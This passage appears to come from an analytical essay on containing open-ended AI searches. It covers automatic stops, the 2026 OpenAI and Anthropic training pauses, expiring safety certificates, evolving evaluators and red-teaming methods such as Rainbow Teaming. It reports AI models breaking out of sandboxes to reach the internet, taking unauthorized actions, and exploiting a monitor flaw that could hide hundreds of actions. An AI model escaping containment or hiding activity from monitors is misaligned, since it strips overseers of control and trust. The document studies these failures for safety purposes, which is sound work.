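Clune gives a more dramatic reason not to rely on people to stop a run. Researchers with the right ingredients and enough computing power might suddenly start a process that keeps producing more capable AI, even though the same computing power had achieved little before. The first scientist to succeed might not realize it until afterwards. Clune compares this to science-fiction stories in which a scientist starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes up to find that it has created sentient life.

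Clune thought in 2019 that this was unlikely to happen soon, and he expected to see signs of progress first. But he thought a large jump could come when nobody believed it was close. His warning is a reason to prepare for such a jump, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

Automatic stops are useful even without such a jump, because ordinary faults can also appear at night. The Darwin Gödel Machine's two-week run would have produced about two candidates in an eight-hour night. A search that made a million candidates in two weeks would produce about 24,000 a night, so a person who checked it each morning would have very little control over it.

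A run can stop automatically when a measurement is unusual, such as a test score far above any earlier one. It can also stop unless someone reviews its progress and renews its permission, perhaps every 12 hours. The second rule would work even if the monitors missed a jump in capability, but it would still allow up to 12 hours of unobserved activity, which the sandbox would have to contain.

False stops take up a larger share of the time in larger runs. Suppose 1% of candidates cause a false alarm, and each alarm pauses the run for up to eight hours until someone arrives. A two-week run of 80 candidates would lose at most about 2% of its time, while a search with a million candidates would be paused almost all the time. A large search should therefore pause completely only for a few serious alarms, such as an attempt to reach an outside computer. For milder alarms, it could hold back just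 the candidate or its lineage until morning.

Long runs may be especially prone to false stops. OpenAI warns that its safeguards for Astra will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. Reviewers can make the opposite mistake. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

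Even so, a false stop usually costs much less than a serious failure. If an overnight pause wastes $1,000 and a real alarm prevents $10 million in damage, pausing is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 10,000 is real. Nobody can estimate this proportion for the jump Clune describes. Still, the calculation supports automatic pauses for serious alarms, provided that the operator saves the run's state so that work can resume.

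Automatic stops can also become part of selection, because if a run discards every flagged candidate, any harmful ones that survive are those the monitor missed. Anthropic modified the monitor it uses during reinforcement learning to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. An evolutionary search would need a similar precaution.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their reinforcement-learning training in the summer and autumn of 2026. These pauses are the best-documented recent examples of developers stopping large AI training runs for safety and deciding when to restart them. The runs were not open-ended searches, because the companies were training particular models for particular purposes, without an archive of candidates that could become parents.

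OpenAI says it made its first pause because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cybersecurity abilities. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI paused the use of advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

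OpenAI restarted its workloads gradually. It examined each one separately and required stronger sandboxes, as well as network controls designed so that a single breach would not open a path to the internet. It also extended its monitoring and trained models on a smaller scale to gather evidence about their behavior. OpenAI says it restarted the large run on August 28, after the new requirements were in place, and that some smaller experiments were still on hold on September 1.

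Despite these conditions, a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of these models resumed on October 1.

Before the second restart, OpenAI tested its barriers much harder. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments and large-scale tests in which its strongest models tried to escape. The Tribune reports that the models found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. Routes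 that are harder to exploit, or that the monitors would detect, may still exist.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety. The reviewers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

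After the unauthorized access by Claude models, Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. The company told Axios that it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most of the training had resumed by August 31, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review, and others an improved monitor.

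A later delay at Anthropic had a different cause. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He writes that no incident prompted the decision, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The company wanted to improve the security of the model's files and the quality of its alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller internal research continued. The delay was still in force in early December, and UNN reports that Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

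"Satisfied" is a weak condition for a restart because the company can decide afterwards what counts as enough. The same essay contains an even looser rule for stopping. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. He may well mean it, but the quoted statement includes no measurement that would show when that point had come.

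Before the run begins, the operator of an open-ended search could set firmer conditions for restarting it after a stop. These might include an attempt to break the repaired sandbox, tests of every candidate in the restored archive, and approval from someone who doesn't depend on the experiment's success. The search could then restart on a small scale, with people reviewing every new candidate. This trial would mainly catch common faults. If ten new candidates all pass, as many as 26% of the search's candidates could still be faulty (at 95% confidence), so people would have to review many more to find a rare fault.

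## Whether safeguards can keep pace with the search

People can test only existing candidates, and a restarted search will soon produce new ones. Sheth and colleagues argue that existing safety methods are unlikely to cope with these new candidates on their own, so researchers should study the risks before open-ended agents are widely used. Their argument starts from the novelty condition, under which an observer who stops learning will find new products increasingly hard to predict.

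### Safety judgments that expire

Let $h(A_u)$ be the harm done by the product of time $u$. An observer who has watched the search until time $t$, and whose knowledge is $M_t$, estimates the risk as

$$R_t(A_u) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_u) \mid M_t]$$

The observer accepts a product if this risk is at most some threshold $\epsilon$. According to Sheth and colleagues, a safety certificate fails if there are times $t < t' < t^*$ for which

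$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

Suppose the safety threshold is $10 of expected damage per candidate. At iteration 10, an observer expects the candidate at iteration 11 to cause $2 of damage and the one at iteration 60 to cause $40. Approving the whole run because the next candidate looks safe would be a mistake.

Both risks in the formula have the same subscript $t$, so the formula covers only danger that the observer can already foresee. The observer could give the approval an expiry date, the last iteration before the expected damage rises above $10. Sheth and colleagues do not propose such a date, but it fits their view that the safety of an open-ended system changes over time.

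The formula does not cover a more worrying case, in which the observer expects little harm from a later product and is wrong. The approval then looks valid until the accident happens. An operator can allow for this by setting an earlier expiry date and by ending the approval whenever the system changes in an important way. Chen and colleagues want a safety check when an agent adopts a change and another when it reuses what it has stored. Expiring certificates are still a proposal for open-ended search.

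### From unpredictable to unsafe

Unpredictable products make harm harder to anticipate, as Sheth and colleagues say, but they don't necessarily cause more harm. If a sandbox limits the damage to $H$ whatever a candidate does, then $R_t(A_u) \le H$ for every observer, however little they know. If $H \le \epsilon$ as well, the certificate can never fail. Tierra comes close to this. Its parasites were harmless to Ray's computer even though he did not foresee them.

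Real sandboxes have flaws. If $q_u$ is the chance that the candidate of time $u$ gets out and $L$ is the most damage it could then do, the limit becomes

$$R_t(A_u) \le H + q_u L$$

If $H$ = $5 and $L$ = $10 million, a one in 10 million chance of escape gives a limit of $6. If later candidates are better at finding flaws and the chance rises to one in 100,000, the limit rises to $105. The danger therefore depends on whether candidates are getting better at breaking this barrier, and operators can test that directly, as OpenAI did when it had its strongest models try to escape. The same reasoning applies to results that people carry out of the sandbox and use.

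It is also doubtful that current searches produce endless novelty. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes experiments in which language models repeatedly rewrote a program, with no selection. Across 120 chains of rewrites from a single starting program and 28 more across seven models, the chains kept returning to a small number of programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) looks at searches that do use selection. About 30% of the lines of code the agents added were identical to lines the same run had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs.

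A fixed safety test may therefore remain useful for longer in today's systems than the formal definition suggests. But 70% of the added lines were not repeats, and an old line can do something new in a different program. These results weaken the claim that existing systems always become less predictable. They don't show that the systems are safe, since a search can also keep returning to a harmful program.

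### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues describe an "impossible triangle" of safety, speed and novelty. Speed is the rate at which a system produces things, and novelty is how original they are. They claim that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse.

The proposed triangle of speed, novelty and safety has been argued for but not measured. The example given is OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. That is about one for every ten skills, which is a concern, but it doesn't support the triangle because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a slower or less inventive registry would have had. A proper test would vary the speed and novelty of a search separately and count the harmful candidates in each run.

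The claim is too strong as stated. Running Tierra on a faster computer produces more organisms per hour without making them less original or more dangerous. An operator who left a network connection open by mistake can close it without losing anything if the search never used it.

A real conflict appears when some resource is already fully in use. Suppose reviewers have $c$ hours a day, the search produces $v$ candidates a day, and each one takes $r(n)$ hours to judge, where $r$ increases with novelty $n$. Reviewing every candidate requires

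$$v \times r(n) \le c$$

Reviewing 2,000 candidates a day at three minutes each takes 100 hours. If stranger candidates take six minutes, the same 100 hours cover only 1,000, so the search has to slow down or some candidates will go unreviewed. An operator can relax this budget limit by adding reviewers or finding faster ways to check. Sheth and colleagues draw a moderate conclusion from the triangle, that developers should state openly how they have balanced the three.

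*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), named after an online community of AI agents, proposes a different trilemma: a society of agents cannot combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanging safety. The paper uses "safety" to mean that the agents keep human values. A sandbox is supposed to prevent damage outside it even if the agents' values get worse, so the trilemma does not count against sandboxes. A sandbox's isolation also need not be complete, since it can block what goes out while people continue to send corrections in.

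### The race of volume

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". People can fall behind because there is too much to read or because they don't understand what they are reading.

The growth rates below are illustrative. Nobody has good figures for them, even in commercial AI research. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting there on how much of the work AI does or how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments.

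Suppose that the output of a search doubles every four months while the number of reviewers stays the same. If they could read everything at the start, the share they can read after $t$ months is

$$C(t) = 2^{-t/4}$$

After a year, it is one eighth.

An automatic screen can postpone the problem. If it passes on a share $f$ of the candidates, reviewers can keep up for

$$4 \log_2(1/f) \text{ months}$$

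A screen that passes 1% of cases to human reviewers keeps the workload within their capacity for about 27 months. Passing on 0.1% extends this to about 40 months, so each tenfold reduction adds about 13 months. Hiring more reviewers also extends the period. If review capacity doubles every year, the ratio of output to capacity doubles every six months. Reviewers can then still read a quarter of all output after a year, and the 1% screen lasts about 40 months.

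These figures describe the reviewers' workload, and harm can grow while that workload remains manageable. Suppose the search initially produces 100 harmful candidates a month and the screen misses 5% of them, so five get through. A year later, with eight times the output, 40 get through each month, even though reviewers read every case they receive. To keep the number at five, the screen's miss rate would have to fall to about 0.6%.

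### The race of understanding

Adding reviewers does not help if none of them can judge what the search produces. Suppose each reviewer independently decides whether a candidate is safe, and the panel follows the majority. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a panel of 11 is right almost 99% of the time. If each is only guessing, the panel is right 50% of the time, whatever its size. If an unfamiliar kind of candidate misleads reviewers so that each is right 40% of the time, the panel of 11 is right only about 25% of the time. Real reviewers also share training and assumptions, so even a skilled panel gains less than this calculation suggests.

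People can sometimes check a result without understanding it. Lo and Zhao describe OpenAI's announcement of September 8, 2026, that about 10,000 agents working together had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, the agents took about 88 hours to reach it, then 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and verify it. Lean's proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the previous ones, even in a proof that no person could follow. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant.

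Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that systems use to judge their own improvement. Formal verifiers are the strongest, and a model's unaided opinion of its own work is the weakest. They found that systems have improved most where the signal is strong. The survey is a sample and its classification of papers is approximate, but the pattern makes sense. It is a problem for containment, because no proof checker can determine whether people would consider an ordinary program's effects harmful. An operator can at best prove narrower properties, such as that a program never opens a network connection.

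### Fast progress toward the wrong target

A search may improve quickly by the wrong standard. Lo and Zhao prove a theorem about this in a simple model of a population whose members choose between two actions.

In each generation, the first action succeeds with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. The same action succeeds for everyone, and only those who chose it leave offspring. A lineage that always picks one action will therefore die out sooner or later. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest if each member picks the first action with probability $p$. If they pick it with probability $f$ instead, the growth lost per generation is

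$$\mathcal{R}_p(f) = p \ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

which Lo and Zhao call growth regret.

The environment then changes once and permanently, moving the best behavior from $p_{\text{old}}$ to $p_{\text{new}}$. A small lineage already behaves in the new best way and never changes. The rest of the population starts with the old behavior and improves in three steps. They generate $n$ variants of themselves, an evaluator keeps the variant closest to its target, $\tilde p$, and learning moves that variant even closer to that target. However, the target is wrong, and nobody corrects it.

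The theorem has three parts:

- Measured against the evaluator's target, the agents improve exponentially, and generating more variants makes them improve faster.
- Their true regret does not go to zero. It approaches $\mathcal{R}_{p_{\text{new}}}(\tilde p)$, however many variants they generate.
- The population as a whole recovers anyway, because the lineage with the right behavior outgrows the others. Its regret eventually shrinks at the rate $2\mathcal{R}_{p_{\text{new}}}(\tilde p)$ per generation, which is slow if the target is only slightly wrong.

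For example, suppose the best behavior changes from 0.4 to 0.6 while the evaluator's target is 0.7. The agents' true regret starts at 0.081, falls toward zero as their behavior approaches 0.6, and then rises to 0.023 as they continue toward 0.7. The evaluator records steady improvement throughout. If the lineage with the best behavior starts as one member in 10,000, it needs roughly 400 generations to make up half the population.

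The recovery requires that some member of the population already has the right behavior and that reproduction depends on real success. Many AI searches do not meet these conditions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the evaluator's score also determines which agents reproduce. If that score measures the wrong thing, selection reinforces the search's errors instead of correcting them.

Lo and Zhao conclude that people may need to limit, slow or suspend self-improvement if it moves faster than safety assessment. In their model, using fewer variants only delays the wrong result. Slowing down therefore helps if people use the extra time to find and correct the error in the target.

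### Evaluators that evolve

The main counterargument is that oversight can improve along with the search. Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that evolve alongside the main system, learn to judge new kinds of output, and are perhaps open-ended themselves, but they report no test of the idea. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built a search whose evaluators evolve, though these evaluators judge quality rather than safety.

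Each candidate in this search is a folder of code that contains agents for doing tasks, evaluators for judging the results, and an agent that edits the whole folder. The run consists of epochs:

1. One evaluator stays frozen for the whole epoch and scores every candidate's work.
2. Meanwhile, the search breeds rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as human grades for mathematical proofs.
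3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it beats the current evaluator on the anchor.
4. Software then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and keeps the others.

The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's success rate, so a few lucky answers aren't enough for an evaluator to take over. The estimate for an evaluator that has been right $S$ times and wrong $F$ times is a low percentile of the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+S, 1+F)$. At the 5th percentile, an evaluator that was right in 9 of 10 cases gets about 0.64, and one that was right in 85 of 100 gets about 0.78.

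Step 4 prevents the mixing of scores from two standards. When Iacob and colleagues left it out, candidate rankings barely changed after a new evaluator replaced the old one, so the better evaluator had little influence on the search.

On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the method's best coding agent passed 82.1% of the reserved tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. The coding agent also had to pass real tests, and the evolving code reviewer provided extra guidance.

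The experiment on scientific papers is more relevant to oversight. A reviewer from the comparison search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones, a weakness that writing agents could exploit. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers accepted by a reviewer that was later replaced, and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and 29–31% of the AI-written ones.

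The correction also led the reviewer to reject many papers that conferences had accepted. Conferences had accepted half of the human papers, and the new reviewer agreed with 80% of their decisions. Together, these figures imply that it accepted about 31 of every 50 papers that conferences had accepted and about one of every 50 they had rejected. A safety monitor with similar error rates would miss very little unsafe behavior but would raise many false alarms. Equal acceptance rates also don't show that the reviewer judged the AI-written papers correctly, because the procedure rewarded rejecting them whatever their quality.

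### What anchors a changing evaluator

Without an outside reference, there is no way to tell whether a new evaluator is better or merely different. Iacob and colleagues had four automated reviewers judge papers written by their best writing agent, and the reviewers accepted 5%, 40%, 86% and 31% of them. No human decisions on these papers were available for comparison, so nobody can tell from these rates alone which reviewer was right.

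The anchor provides the reference for the evaluators. Let $Q(e)$ be the true score of evaluator $e$ on the anchor, and suppose every estimate of such a score is within $\eta$ of the truth. If the search picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

If the error is at most 2 points, the new evaluator can be at most 4 points worse than the old one. This guarantee helps prevent gradual decline, but it covers only the kinds of examples in the anchor.

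A safety anchor might be a set of past candidates that people had labeled harmful or harmless. If nobody added to it, the evaluator could keep improving on the old examples while the search moved on to candidates unlike any of them. People would have to label new examples regularly, which is much less work than reviewing every candidate but still requires them to understand what they label. Iacob and colleagues recognize that the anchor may limit how good an evaluator can get. Their pool of accepted AI-written papers goes beyond the anchor, but no person checked that each paper deserved rejection.

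A safety evaluator would also need more independence than this system's reviewer has. The coding agent and its reviewer share a folder, and 83% of accepted code changes in the DeepSWE run affected code that both used, as did 90% on another programming benchmark. Sharing code lets one improvement help both, but it could also give both the same blind spot. An operator could avoid this by evolving safety evaluators in a separate archive, perhaps with a different underlying model, and by keeping the anchor and the replacement rule out of reach of both searches. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the software that runs the search and computes scores stays fixed.

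### Searching for safety tests

Open-ended methods can also generate the tests. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming, which searches for many different prompts that lead a language model to give unsafe answers. It uses MAP-Elites to keep the best prompt in each square of a grid, with types of risk along one side and styles of prompt along the other. The search picks a stored prompt and a square, rewrites the prompt to fit that square, and tries it on the model under test. A judge then decides whether to keep the new prompt.

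A search for the single most effective prompt could return the same weakness in a hundred wordings. A grid of ten risk types and ten prompt styles instead gives the search 100 squares to fill, and an empty square shows where testing is thin. The prompts can then be used in safety training, which also needs varied examples to work against many kinds of misuse.

Rainbow Teaming still depends on people to choose the categories, so it has no category for a risk that nobody has named. It also tests only one model at a time. Sheth and colleagues propose, as a direction for research, extending such methods to whole open-ended systems, with testers trying to push a run toward unsafe products as it develops. This would be much harder, because a test that fails against current candidates might succeed against their descendants, so testers would have to keep their old tests and repeat them.

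### Robustness, futility and low stakes

Supporters of open-endedness point out that it can make AI safer, because varied tests expose weaknesses and an agent trained in many environments may cope better with a new one. Sheth and colleagues call this an important argument but reply that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict. Both points are fair, but they apply at different stages, since robustness is a benefit of the finished agent and containment covers everything the search tries before producing it.

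Others hope that groups of agents will come to cooperate without anyone making them. Sheth and colleagues answer that agents can coordinate without being safe. They are right, since agents can cooperate on something harmful.

A more pessimistic view is that open-ended systems are so hard to constrain that safeguards will either fail or stifle them. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early safety research, not broad limits on development. That answers the worry about stifling, but not the claim that safeguards will fail. Perfect prediction is impossible, as the pessimists say, but some safeguards, such as containers and spending limits, don't depend on it, and people can look for and repair their engineering flaws. The pessimistic view is strongest where safety depends on judging unfamiliar outputs.

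Much research in this field may need few of these precautions. Sheth and colleagues agree that art and games can tolerate more free exploration than robotics or drug discovery. A time limit and an ordinary backup are probably enough for a search that breeds pictures inside a closed program, and elaborate oversight would waste effort that riskier experiments need. But an experiment's subject is a poor guide to its stakes. A search for better game levels is no longer low-stakes if it uses coding agents with a command shell and an internet connection. The operator should judge the stakes by what candidates can reach and how people will use the results.

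### Forking a run to see how predictable it is

Ecoffet and colleagues want researchers to study control in low-stakes systems before the problem becomes critical. Their main proposal is the forked run, in which researchers copy a system partway through a run and let the copies continue separately. The more similar the copies end up, the more their shared history, rather than chance after the split, determined the result. The idea comes from biology, where Stephen Jay Gould asked whether replaying the history of life would produce humans again.

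They also propose testing control by varying the settings of a search widely and looking for ones that reliably change its results. In another experiment they suggest, researchers would train a controller that receives an exact description of the desired outcome and chooses the incentives most likely to produce it. This would leave open how to describe what people want, but it would show how far anyone can steer a search when the goal is clear.

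*Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) reports something close to the forking experiment in two kinds of simulated world. The first consists of cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Because these have no randomness of their own, the researchers flipped 1% of the cells at each of 24 branching points, made four continuations from each, and compared them after 64 steps. The second is Flow-Lenia, a world of moving, lifelike patterns. The researchers took 15 saved states from each of ten runs and continued each state three times with new random seeds, producing 450 continuations. They then used an image model to measure how different the resulting patterns looked.

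These experiments show that forking is practical in small worlds. But they measure differences between patterns, and a large difference is not necessarily dangerous. Ecoffet and colleagues also cite studies from 1998 and 2004 on the role of chance in digital evolution, but say those studies did not consider safety or control.

Searches that use language models are harder to repeat. *Habitats* (2026) evolves goals for agents and reports three separate runs with recorded random seeds, but the seeds do not control the language model's answers. The runs also share no history, so comparing them doesn't provide the evidence a fork would. In *AgentGA* (2026), which evolves programs, neither the model calls nor the evolutionary software has a fixed seed, so nobody can replay a run from a seed.

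An operator can fork a run without replaying it exactly, by saving the archive and everything else that affects the next cycle, then continuing from that point several times. The continuations will differ because the language model's answers vary. EvoTrace, the collection of records behind *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, contains the full code of past runs and the environments needed to replay them, so researchers could use it to start such experiments without repeating the original searches.

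Forking a run into several copies could help an operator decide how long a safety certificate should last. Suppose an operator splits a run at iteration 40 into 20 copies and tests each new candidate for safety. If every copy passes for the first ten iterations after the split but four fail by the twentieth, the certificate should expire after ten iterations at most. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace, continuing 20 copies for 20 iterations would take about three and a half days if they all ran at once, and would use five times as much computation as that system's original run. The operator would still need a wide safety margin, because even if all 20 copies pass, as many as 14% of possible continuations could fail (at 95% confidence).
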